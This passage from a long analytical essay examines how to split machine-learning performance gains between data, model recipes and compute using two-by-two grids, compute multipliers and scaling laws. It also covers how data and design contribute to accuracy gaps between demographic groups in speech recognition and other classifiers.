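| Mathematics | 68.83 | 72.77 | 72.07 | 75.40 |
| Programming | 74.68 | 79.20 | 81.98 | 80.73 |
| Reasoning | 53.35 | 55.75 | 59.05 | 58.05 |
| Overall | 63.03 | 66.95 | 68.61 | 69.12 |

Data contribute 3.92 points (64%) of the total gain of 6.09, the architecture 1.66 (27%) and the settings 0.51 (8%). The evidence that the new data help is strong, at least with the old architecture and settings, because all 13 individual scores rose when the developers introduced the new data. The overall contribution of the settings is much less certain, because the developers report no repeated runs for these four configurations. In a separate test, halving the batch size (the amount of text per training step) and adjusting the learning rate to match changed the average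 benchmark score by 0.46 points, nearly as much as the 0.51 attributed to the settings.

The developers trained four of the eight possible systems, which is enough for one of the six orders. The table shows the four situations in which one could measure the contribution of the new data, and how many of the six orders include each:

| What has already changed | Contribution of the new data | Orders |
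|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.92 | 2 |
| Architecture | Not measured | 1 |
| Settings | Not measured | 1 |
| Architecture and settings | Not measured | 2 |

Only a third of the data's Shapley value therefore rests on a measured number. The other two thirds could raise or lower the data's share considerably. The developers would have had to train the new architecture and settings on the old texts to learn what the new data add to an otherwise finished system. This comparison is the relevant one for a team that already has the new architecture and settings and is deciding whether to pay for better data.

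Changing the architecture first would have shown whether it helps on the old texts, and changing the settings first would have shown whether they suit the old architecture and data. They might not, because the developers had chosen them through experiments for the new model. The new architecture first ran with the baseline settings, so its 1.66 points may understate what it contributes after tuning.

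The mathematics scores give a reason to suspect such an interaction. They fell by 0.70 points with the new architecture, then rose by 3.33 with the new settings. In earlier experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, the developers had found that one part of the new architecture, a more selective form of memory called Kimi Delta Attention, improved mathematics by 2 to 6 points. The new architecture may have needed different settings to do well at mathematics in the larger, 80-billion-parameter model.

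One more run, using the new data and settings with the old architecture, could test this explanation. If that system scored well below 75.40 in mathematics, the new architecture would be helping once the settings were right. The same run would complete a second order, in which the settings change before the architecture. If the contributions were similar in both orders, readers could have more trust in the published split between architecture and settings.

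### Three of the four scores

Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, came closer to completing a two-by-two grid. They studied encoders, which are models that represent text for tasks such as classification and search. ModernBERT's developers had reported higher scores than those of DeBERTaV3, an older design, but had not disclosed their training data, so readers couldn't tell whether the improvement came from the data or the design.

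Antoun and colleagues took a French DeBERTaV3 model whose training data are public and trained ModernBERT on the same data. They also trained ModernBERT on a filtered French collection, using the same tokenizer throughout. The table gives accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

| | DeBERTaV3 | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 84.82 ± 0.54 | 83.28 ± 0.34 |
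| Filtered data | Not trained | 83.66 ± 0.67 |

Using the scores in the table, the gap between DeBERTaV3 on the original data and ModernBERT on the filtered data is 83.66 − 84.82 = −1.16. If we split it by changing the recipe first, the recipe contributes 83.28 − 84.82 = −1.54 and the data contribute 83.66 − 83.28 = +0.38.

The other order requires the missing score, which is DeBERTaV3's score on the filtered data. If that score is x, the data contribute x − 84.82 and the recipe contributes 83.66 − x. The interaction is 85.20 − x, so the two orders agree only if x is 85.20.

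ModernBERT's recipe would score higher than DeBERTaV3's on the filtered data only if x were below 83.66, so filtering would have to lower DeBERTaV3's score by more than 1.16 points. That seems unlikely, since ModernBERT scored slightly higher with the filtered data. The size of the recipe's disadvantage is much less certain. If x were 86, the disadvantage would be 2.34 points instead of 1.54.

The ± figures come from five rounds of fine-tuning, the short final training that adapts a model to a task. If they are standard deviations, the recipe's −1.54 is more than five standard errors from zero, while the data's +0.38 is only about one. Antoun and colleagues did not repeat the initial training, so the ± figures leave out the variation between full training runs and are probably too small for both contributions.

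On the other tasks, Antoun and colleagues' written summary is more favourable to the filtered data than their scores are. They write that these data slightly improved ModernBERT's results in question answering, review classification and XNLI. In their table, only XNLI and the exact-match score for question answering improved, with exact match rising from 61.47 to 62.07. The question-answering F1 score, which gives partial credit, fell from 81.34 to 81.11, and classification fell from 95.18 to 95.04. All these differences are small, the largest being about two standard errors, so the table doesn't establish that filtering helped or hurt overall.

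Even the data's contribution to F1 changed sign after a further stage of training on longer documents. ModernBERT then scored 81.68 with the original data and 82.19 with the filtered data. The change could be due to an interaction between the data and the extra stage, to noise, or to the different long documents that Antoun and colleagues selected from each collection.

DeBERTaV3 also made only one pass over the original collection of 275 billion tokens, while ModernBERT made more than three, for a total of a trillion tokens. ModernBERT still scored lower, so with an equal number of tokens it would probably have been further behind. But DeBERTaV3 took about 2,700 GPU-hours to train and ModernBERT took 1,300, partly because the DeBERTaV3 code lacked some speed improvements. We therefore can't say which recipe would score higher with equal GPU time.

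The unequal number of passes also affects the data's contribution. The filtered collection contains about a trillion tokens, so ModernBERT trained on it with little or no repetition. The +0.38 therefore combines the effect of filtering with the effect of replacing repeated text with new text. To separate the two effects, Antoun and colleagues could have trained ModernBERT on 275 billion filtered tokens for the same number of passes as before.

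The French results make it plausible that ModernBERT's undisclosed data contributed to its reported lead over DeBERTaV3, but they can't be used to split that lead between data and model. The lead was reported for English models trained on different datasets, and for those we still have results for only two of the four combinations of model and data.

For the largest language models, often nobody would want to pay to train the missing system. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge argues that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would do substantially worse on every benchmark, even with more data of the same kind. He adds that nobody released such a model, and probably nobody trained one, so it is easy to attribute gains from better data to scale or other advances. His prediction is plausible, but it is only an estimate of the missing score, so we cannot use it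 to determine how much of the improvement came from data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, gives a rough breakdown of a gap in training cost, based on only two systems. A small modern model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs about 600 times less to train. The post suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering optimizations and 8 from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but so would many other combinations. Multiplying them also assumes that each improvement cuts the cost by the same factor, regardless of which others have already been made.

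### Seven recipes and seven text collections

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this kind of assumption by pairing every recipe with every text collection, using one of each from each year between 2019 and 2025. The experiment is on Dwarkesh Patel's website. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and contains text that a trained classifier selected as useful.

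The 49 systems contain 441 two-by-two grids, one for each choice of two recipes and two collections. We could therefore compare, for example, progress from 2019 to 2022 with progress from 2022 to 2025. Patel and Han measured performance with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that mostly consist of multiple-choice questions. They did not use loss on a fixed text because the training texts varied.

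Benchmarks may also bias the comparison. Millidge observes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that "high quality" data often means data suited to the tasks developers care about, including the benchmarks themselves. If newer datasets resemble benchmark questions more closely than older ones do, part of their measured advantage comes from that resemblance. The advantage would still be real, but it might be smaller on other uses of language.

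Patel and Han express their main results as compute multipliers. At a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, they report multipliers of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes. The data multiplier means that a system trained on the new data needs one twelfth of the training compute to match the score it would reach with the old data. They report that the joint gain from better data and recipes averaged a factor of 1.57 a year.

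If the two improvements were independent, their separate savings of 12.0 and 3.7 would combine to 12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44. The joint gain of 1.57 a year compounds to 1.57⁶ ≈ 15 over six years, about a third of that. This suggests that at least one factor's contribution depends on the version of the other.

To calculate both orders, we need to know which recipe Patel and Han used to measure the data multiplier, and which collection they used to measure the recipe multiplier. Patel and Han do not specify either in their text. Suppose that both multipliers start from the 2019 pair, and that the joint rate applies to the whole period at the same budget. Because multipliers combine by multiplication, we divide their logarithms to obtain shares that add up to 100%:

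| Order | Data | Recipe | Data's share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data change first | 12.0 | 15/12.0 ≈ 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipe changes first | 15/3.7 ≈ 4.0 | 3.7 | 52% |

In this case, a developer with the 2019 recipe would need only a twelfth of the compute after switching to the 2025 data, and one with the 2025 recipe would need about a quarter. Switching to the 2025 recipe would save even less for a developer who already had the 2025 data, because a multiplier of 1.25 saves only 20% of the compute.

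If we instead measured both multipliers against the 2025 version of the other factor, the same calculation would give 52% when the data change first and 92% when they change last. Good data and good recipes would then strengthen each other instead of partly duplicating each other's benefits. The range would be the same, but the advice to a developer with the 2019 recipe would be quite different.

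If the data multiplier used the 2019 recipe and the recipe multiplier used the 2025 collection, the two steps would form a single path from the oldest pair to the newest. Their product should then equal the joint gain, provided multipliers are the same at every budget. Since 44 is far from 15, this combination doesn't fit the reported numbers well. Patel and Han also compared recipes by their loss on FineWeb-Edu, so they may have used an intermediate collection for the recipe multiplier too. In that case, the reported figures would not give the split between the 2019 and 2025 pairs in either order.

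Data account for more than half of the gain in both rows of the table, which supports the study's title, but the lower share is barely above half. If the joint gain were 1.54 a year instead of 1.57, data's share would fall slightly below half when the recipe changes first. It is much safer to claim that data contributed a large part of the gain than that they contributed most of it under every baseline.

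### Why an additive fit can hide an interaction

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. They base this on the grid's benchmark scores, where a formula that adds a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variance. That finding can be correct even if the compute multipliers depend strongly on the baseline.

One reason is the change of units from benchmark points to compute multipliers. Suppose a new recipe adds 2 points, new data add 4, and the two together add exactly 6, so there is no interaction in points. If the old system would need 3.7 times as much compute to gain 2 points, 12 times as much to gain 4, and 15 times as much to gain 6, the multipliers would be 3.7, 12 and 15, as in the calculation above. But going from 4 points to 6 would then take only 1.25 times as much compute, which is remarkably little when the first 4 points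 took 12 times as much, so the change of units is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The grid also uses a smaller compute budget of about 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a third of the budget for the reported multipliers, and the benefit of better data or a better recipe can change with scale.

The 88% is also weaker evidence of independence than it sounds. In the earlier example with scores of 60, 72, 58 and 80, an additive formula explains 92% of the variance, even though the recipe's contribution changes sign.

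The fit uses all 49 systems in the seven-by-seven grid, while a split of the full gap between 2019 and 2025 uses only the four corners. Suppose the interaction grows steadily as both factors become newer, and the data's average effect is twice the recipe's. If interaction accounted for all of the unexplained 12%, its size at the corners would be 83% of the total gap. If it accounted for only 3% and noise for the other 9%, it would still be 41% of the gap. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how an interaction can be small across the whole grid and still be large in the comparison between 2019 and 2025.

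Patel and Han trained each system in the grid with only one seed, so the unexplained 12% includes both noise and interaction. Noise would make the effects look less additive than they are. It also makes the score at any single corner of the grid unreliable, and the interaction depends on four such scores and has a larger standard error than either contribution.

No reply or replication seems to have been published by early December 2026. In the comments on the study, one reader argues for using perplexity as the outcome, a measure based on how well a model predicts text. That would reduce the noise from benchmark questions, but someone would still have to choose a text that favours none of the seven collections.

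Repeating only the four corner systems would be more informative about the baseline. With five seeds each, this would take 20 runs per budget once the settings were chosen, less than half the number in the original grid. Running them at several budgets would also give the compute multipliers for both orders, without assuming which recipe or collection stayed fixed.

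## How compute scale and units of measurement change the split

The choice of unit can create or remove an interaction between data and recipes. Patel and Han's results suggested that the two may interact when gains are measured in compute multipliers but not when they are measured in benchmark points.

Suppose a system answers 20% of questions correctly with the old data and old recipe, 40% with the new data and old recipe, 30% with the old data and new recipe, and 60% with both new. The new data add 20 percentage points under the old recipe and 30 under the new one, so the interaction is 10 points. There is no interaction when gains are measured as ratios, because the new data double the score under either recipe.

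The table shows the share of the gain that comes from data when the gain is measured in each of four units. For ratios, the shares are again of the logarithmic gain. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

| Unit | Data change first | Data change second |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 50% | 75% |
| Ratio of correct answers | 63% | 63% |
| Ratio of odds | 55% | 70% |
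| Ratio of wrong answers | 42% | 81% |

Whether we count right or wrong answers can change the split. Accuracy has a ceiling, so a change that adds 10 points to a score of 50% cannot add 10 points to a score of 95%. The logarithm of the odds (log-odds) has no ceiling. Going from 98% to 99% adds only one point of accuracy but roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer.

VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of two scales, differences or ratios. Readers who are told only that data and recipe interact therefore learn little beyond that both matter. VanderWeele and Knol favour differences for decisions about limited resources. In one of their examples, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses cure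 three more people in the first group and six more in the second. Similarly, a developer who can use the new data with only one recipe, and wants as many correct answers as possible, should compare gains in percentage points.

### Interactions that no change of units can remove

Psychologists ran into this problem when they measured memory by the proportion of words people recalled. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that such results are hard to interpret without knowing how response probability relates to the mental quantity being studied. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the point with a 100 km drive, where speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

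Rescaling can remove an interaction only if neither factor's effect changes sign. In the earlier example with scores of 60, 72, 58 and 80, the new recipe lowers the score with the old data and raises it with the new data. Any unit that preserves the order of the scores will show the same reversal. So a sign reversal that isn't noise is stronger evidence of a real interaction than a difference in size between two positive contributions.

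Genetic data show how often the unit matters. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, found 188 statistically significant interactions between sex and genetic scores for traits such as height. Taking the logarithm of the trait made 23% of them non-significant, including a very strong one for height. Most of the interactions for testosterone stayed significant under every rescaling they tried. A non-significant interaction may not be zero, but the result is a good reason to try more than one unit.

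Changing the unit of a single score, such as from accuracy to log-odds, doesn't reverse the sign of a recipe's contribution, but changing the unit before averaging several benchmarks can. For example, if a recipe raises accuracy on an easy benchmark from 98% to 99% and lowers it on a hard one from 50% to 48.5%, average accuracy falls but average log-odds rise.

### From loss to compute multipliers

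A language model's loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Differences in loss are therefore already ratios of probabilities. Some of this loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest typically falls with training compute C according to a power law:

L − E = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, E is its irreducible part, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. A compute multiplier of m therefore multiplies the reducible loss by m^(−α). If α is 0.093, doubling the multiplier lowers the reducible loss by only 6%, and a 1% error in the reducible loss changes the multiplier by about 11%. An interaction can therefore be substantial when measured in compute even if it is too small to notice in the loss.

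This conversion assumes that the two systems have the same α. If α differs, the multiplier changes with compute, so no single number describes the improvement.

### Measuring how multipliers change with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether multipliers stay constant. It compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that processes text one token at a time. Every model used the same tokenizer and the same collection of web text.

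The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component to see how much it contributes. The researchers swapped older components into a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model needed with each one to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalization step, which keeps the model's internal values in a stable range. A newer optimizer gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

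They then built a "Retro" Transformer with four of these components in their older form. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

These two comparisons are not independent evidence, because the second includes the same four changes and overshoots by almost the same factor, about 2.7. The method of measurement also matters. Gundlach and colleagues took the 1.33 from curves fitted to many models, while individual training runs gave 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

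They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than in a Model T. This explanation depends on the baseline, because each ablation removes a component from an otherwise modern system. Suppose two new components together triple efficiency, and removing either one halves it. Multiplying the two losses predicts a fourfold gain, which is too high. Adding either component alone to the old system would make it 1.5 times as efficient, and multiplying those gains predicts a 2.25-fold gain, which is too low.

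An overestimate from ablations can mean that improvements help each other. If Patel and Han measured both multipliers from the 2019 pair, the same kind of overestimate would mean the opposite, that each improvement adds less when combined with the other.

To see the effect of compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and fitted power laws to the best results at 10¹⁶ operations and above. By the usual formula, their largest Transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

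The fitted α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

Their fitted curves give the following losses at two budgets within the range of the experiments:

| | 10¹⁶ operations | 10¹⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.26 | 4.78 |
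| Modern Transformer | 4.70 | 4.16 |

In this two-by-two grid, compute takes the place of data. Changing the architecture lowers the loss by 0.56 at the smaller budget and 0.62 at the larger one, so the interaction is only 0.06. Measured in compute, the same change looks much larger. An LSTM with 10¹⁶ operations uses about 7 times as much compute as a Transformer that matches its loss, and one with 10¹⁷ operations uses about 14 times as much.

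The multiplier at 10¹⁶ operations also depends on which system has that budget. It is 7 if the LSTM does, but an LSTM needs about 15 times as much compute to match a Transformer with 10¹⁶ operations. A report should therefore state which system the budget refers to.

### 63% progress a year, or none

Gundlach and colleagues use this result to show that one series of models can appear to make rapid progress or none at all. The models are mixture-of-experts Transformers, which contain many subnetworks but use only a few for each token, whereas a dense Transformer uses all of its parameters for every token. The recipe stays the same while compute grows 4.1-fold each year, roughly the historical rate for notable models.

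For each model in the series, we can ask how much compute an LSTM would need to match it. The LSTM improves more slowly with compute, so it needs a larger multiple each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the multiple grows by about 63% a year. The mixture of experts adds a constant factor of 2 over a dense Transformer, by their assumption, so that multiplier doesn't grow at all. With an arbitrary starting value of 100 for the LSTM comparison, the series looks like this:

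| Year | Relative compute | Multiplier against an LSTM | Multiplier against a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 433 | 2 |

Nobody invents anything during these three years, so the LSTM column grows because larger compute budgets increase an advantage the Transformer already had. An analyst who called this growth "algorithmic progress" would be attributing the interaction between compute and architecture entirely to new algorithms.

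The constant factor of 2 may be wrong. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models and found that the advantage of a mixture of experts grows with compute. For one design, they predicted a more than 7-fold advantage at 10²² operations. When they trained two models on a trillion tokens, a mixture of experts that used 0.85 billion parameters per token matched a dense model with 6.1 billion.

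Their fitted formula implies that this design's advantage grows by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, using the dense baseline would give about 15% annual progress instead of none. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged.

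The main argument holds either way. If we take the series' own recipe as the baseline, the multiplier is 1 every year and progress is zero. This matters for forecasts because rapid growth against an old baseline doesn't necessarily mean that next year's recipe will beat this year's. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of scale-dependent algorithms as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress forward, and as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute would be ineffective.

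### How this compares with the wage problem

The mathematics is very close to that of the pay gap. Taking logarithms of the power law gives a straight line:

log(L − E) = log A − α log C

The logarithm of compute corresponds to experience, and each architecture corresponds to a pay rule with slope −α. The interaction is again the difference in log compute times the difference in slopes. For a tenfold increase in compute, it is 2.30 × (0.093 − 0.067) ≈ 0.06, or about 6% of the reducible loss.

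However, a wage study has only two natural baselines, whereas a baseline for an AI performance gap combines an algorithm with a compute level, and there are many of each. The compute level also rises as developers spend more, so the choice of algorithm can change a growth rate as well as the shares of a fixed gap attributed to data and model.

A multiplier may also not exist. If an old algorithm stops improving at some level of loss, no amount of compute will let it match a model with lower loss. Even if it might eventually reach that loss, nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a modern frontier model, so the analyst has to extrapolate the baseline into a range with no data. This resembles the overlap problem for one model on two populations.

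That extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. Gundlach and colleagues extend curves that end near 10¹⁷ operations to 1.3 × 10²², the level they use for 2023. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM, compared with the 22,000-fold estimate of Ho and colleagues. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of their total to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between parameters and training tokens.

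Varying the difference in α between the two architectures by 25% in each direction, while holding the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, gave totals from 485 to 35,860. Better-tuned LSTMs could also reduce the difference, and researchers have put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than Transformers. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows within the tested range is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of that advantage at 2023 budgets.

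Gundlach and colleagues used a published formula for the loss to calculate the effect of rebalancing parameters and tokens, assuming that developers had followed older advice on that balance. They did not measure the effect in their own runs.

### Whether data effects change with scale

Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with datasets, so their results concern only how recipe and compute interact. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) varied the data in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 datasets from the same web source, 14 by filtering and 9 using text rewritten by a language model, some of it mixed with the original. They then trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, all using one standard Transformer design.

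For each dataset, they fitted

L(N, D) = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If better data only made each token worth more by a constant factor, B would change and the exponents would stay the same. Ardalani and colleagues found that both the coefficients and the exponents changed, so the benefit of one dataset over another depends on scale.

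Some of the fitted curves cross, so the best dataset at a small budget is not the best at a large one. Switching between two such datasets therefore helps at one budget and hurts at another, whatever units are used. The ranking of datasets also depends on whether compute, model size or the number of tokens is the limiting resource. In mixtures of natural and rewritten text, the best proportion changed with compute.

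Their largest figures are less certain. They report that removing exact duplicates, which left 83% of the text, made training 100 times as compute-efficient. Also removing near-duplicates raised this to about 300 times. By comparison, Gundlach and colleagues estimated from earlier studies that better data had improved efficiency by a factor of at most about 3, though they called that estimate highly uncertain.

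The filtered datasets supported runs of up to 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10²¹ operations. Ardalani and colleagues extend their curves to a compute budget about 20,000 times larger, that of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Over that range, a small error in an exponent could greatly shift the point where two curves cross.

They also found the fits unstable. When they tested the standard formula on 299 pairs of training and test collections, 59% of the fits gave an irreducible loss close to zero, which is implausible for real text. More stable fits preserved the broad trends, so the shifts in the exponents are probably not just artefacts. But the filters' rankings by fitted constants agreed only moderately across test collections, with average rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.46, so a filter's exponent depends partly on which test collection is used.

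The training settings are another possible cause of the crossings. Ardalani and colleagues used the same peak learning rate and batch size for every dataset and model size. Given the reversal that Wang and colleagues found, some crossings might disappear if the settings were tuned for each dataset.

One study varies recipe and compute on a single dataset, and the other varies data and compute under a single recipe. Neither measures whether the data contributes a different amount under a new recipe than under an old one, or whether that difference grows with compute. To find out, a developer would need at least eight systems, one for each combination of two datasets, two recipes and two compute budgets.

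## Finding out why a system serves some groups of people worse

Commercial speech recognition systems have made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, and similar gaps exist in face recognition and between languages. Researchers disagree about whether these gaps come from the training data or from the design of the models. They can also use the two-by-two grid of data and recipes to study this question, by measuring the difference between two groups' scores in each cell, but most studies fill only part of the grid.

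### The dispute over data and design

Many researchers believe that a model does badly on people who are rare in its training data. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review of the field, calls the composition of the training data the "primary cause" of unequal error rates and recommends collecting more diverse recordings. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) listed biased data and biased programmers as two prominent theories and considered it likely that both contribute.

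Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, disputes the belief that a model only reflects its dataset. Hooker accepts that scarce examples lead to higher error rates, but argues that design choices affect how much higher. Compressing a model reduces accuracy most on rare groups. Some privacy techniques, which limit what a model can learn from any one example, reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. The learning rate and the length of training matter too, because models learn rare and difficult examples late. Hooker adds that changing the design is often easier than repairing the data, since developers may not know which groups are affected or may lack labels for them.

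This is an argument about an interaction. Suppose that two groups' accuracy differs as follows, in percentage points:

| | Compressed model | Uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced data | 10 | 6 |
| Balanced data | 0 | 0 |

If a developer with a compressed model and unbalanced data balances the data first, the data account for all 10 points of the gap. If the developer stops compressing the model first, the design accounts for 4 points and the data for 6. Someone who blames the data can correctly say that balanced data would remove the whole gap, and Hooker can correctly reply that a developer who has no balanced data could still remove 4 points by not compressing the model.

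The disagreement is also partly about words. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, separates the question of where bias arises from who is responsible for it, and finds that bias can arise in data collection, algorithm design and model building.

### Two baselines, and two ways to close a gap

Researchers studying a gap between groups can hold the system fixed and use one group as the baseline, or change the training data or recipe and use one of the systems as the baseline. Studies often make only one of these comparisons.

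The size of the gap also does not show which group's performance has changed, so readers need each group's score as well. If a model is right 95% of the time for one group and 90% for another, the gap falls from 5 points to 2 when the lower score rises to 93%, but also when the higher score drops to 92%, which helps neither group. The second case is known as levelling down, and *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) examines it in image classifiers trained to be fair.

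### Bias, variance and noise

"More data" can mean more people or more information about each person. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate the two by dividing each group's average error into three parts:

Error = noise + bias + variance

Imagine training the same recipe many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. For each case, take the average of the resulting predictions, or the majority vote if the outcome is yes-or-no. This is the main prediction. The three parts are then:

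- **Noise** is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the recorded covariates.
- **Bias** is the loss that arises because the main prediction differs from the best possible one. The word does not mean unfairness here.
- **Variance** is the loss that arises because individual models differ from the main prediction.

The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. More training examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. Only new variables can reduce noise, so if the records contain less information about what determines one group's outcomes, collecting more of the same records will not reduce that part of the gap.

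However, variance depends on the model as well as the data. In a linear regression with p coefficients, n examples and noise variance σ², it is roughly σ²p/n. A developer can lower it by collecting more examples or by using a simpler model, and each change matters less once the other has been made. For yes-or-no outcomes, variance can also lower the error rate. When the majority vote is wrong for some case, a model that departs from it is right, so more data can make the system worse for a group with many such cases.

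Chen and colleagues tested their approach on census records of 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points, compared with the 6 they measured.

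The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women. This gap is about 8 points, and the estimated gap with unlimited data was also about 8. If the extrapolation is right, data from more people would narrow the gap in the other kind of error but not in this one.

The researchers also looked for where new variables might help. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. The gap was much smaller in other occupations, where the model missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest recording managerial jobs in more detail, since the existing variables may explain men's salaries better than women's.

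In their hospital data, predictions of death had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the 25,879 patients. White patients had a higher error, although they made up 70.8%. A group's size alone therefore does not determine how well a model serves it, and a shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation in this case.

### Speech recognition

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

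Speech recognition systems of the time generally had an acoustic model, trained on recordings, and a language model, trained on text to predict likely words. Koenecke and colleagues first looked for a problem in the language model. The systems' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words each group used. The companies' language models were not available, so the researchers tested three public ones. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better on average. GPT-2, for example, had a perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers (lower is better).

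The Black speakers' lower average perplexity hid a weakness in GPT-2, whose perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor", a form common in African American Vernacular English, but only 67 for "he's a pastor". Koenecke and colleagues think the average was lower partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words in these interviews.

The researchers then compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said word for word the same. The average error rate across the five systems was 0.19 for Black speakers and 0.10 for white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues describe the gap as equally large on these phrases as overall and trace it to the acoustic models. The ratio is about two in both comparisons, but the difference is 0.10 on identical phrases and 0.16 overall. The test is strong evidence that the systems handle the two groups' speech sounds differently, but it does not establish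 that sound accounts for the entire gap.

The groups are tested on identical phrases, so the study compares groups within fixed systems. It cannot separate the effects of dataset and recipe, because the five systems differ in both and the researchers retrained none of them. They call a lack of recordings from Black speakers the "likely cause". That is plausible, but the design of the acoustic models could also contribute. *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on AI note-taking in nursing, similarly attributes a gap to training data after describing a test in which four finished systems did worse for Black home-care patients than for white ones.

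**Changing the training speakers.** *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) did retrain its models, using nine mixtures of male and female voices, though the task was detecting fake audio rather than transcribing speech. For 31 of 32 methods of producing fake audio, the gender that dominated training had the advantage at test time. This is good evidence that data can cause a gap. The detailed results use only one model, WavLM-Base+, as the baseline, so we can't tell from them how much the effect depends on the recipe.

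*Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) retrained only a small part of the system and obtained a different result. It trained simple classifiers to recognise speech sounds from the internal representations of larger models. In the later layers, the same groups of speakers did best whichever group the classifiers were trained on. The disadvantage was apparently already in the larger models' representations. But these depend on both the models' training data and their design, and the experiment changed neither.

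Other evidence suggests that the data and the model interact. *The Voice of Equity* (2026), a study of detecting cognitive impairment from speech, found that how well bias-reduction techniques worked depended on the model's architecture. For example, altering the voices in the recordings made one model fairer to older adults.

Even a full grid can mislead if each cell contains only one training run, because some of the gap may be due to chance. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model using 460 hours of recordings. They varied how much the model compressed the audio and repeated the training with different random seeds, which mainly affect the order of the examples.

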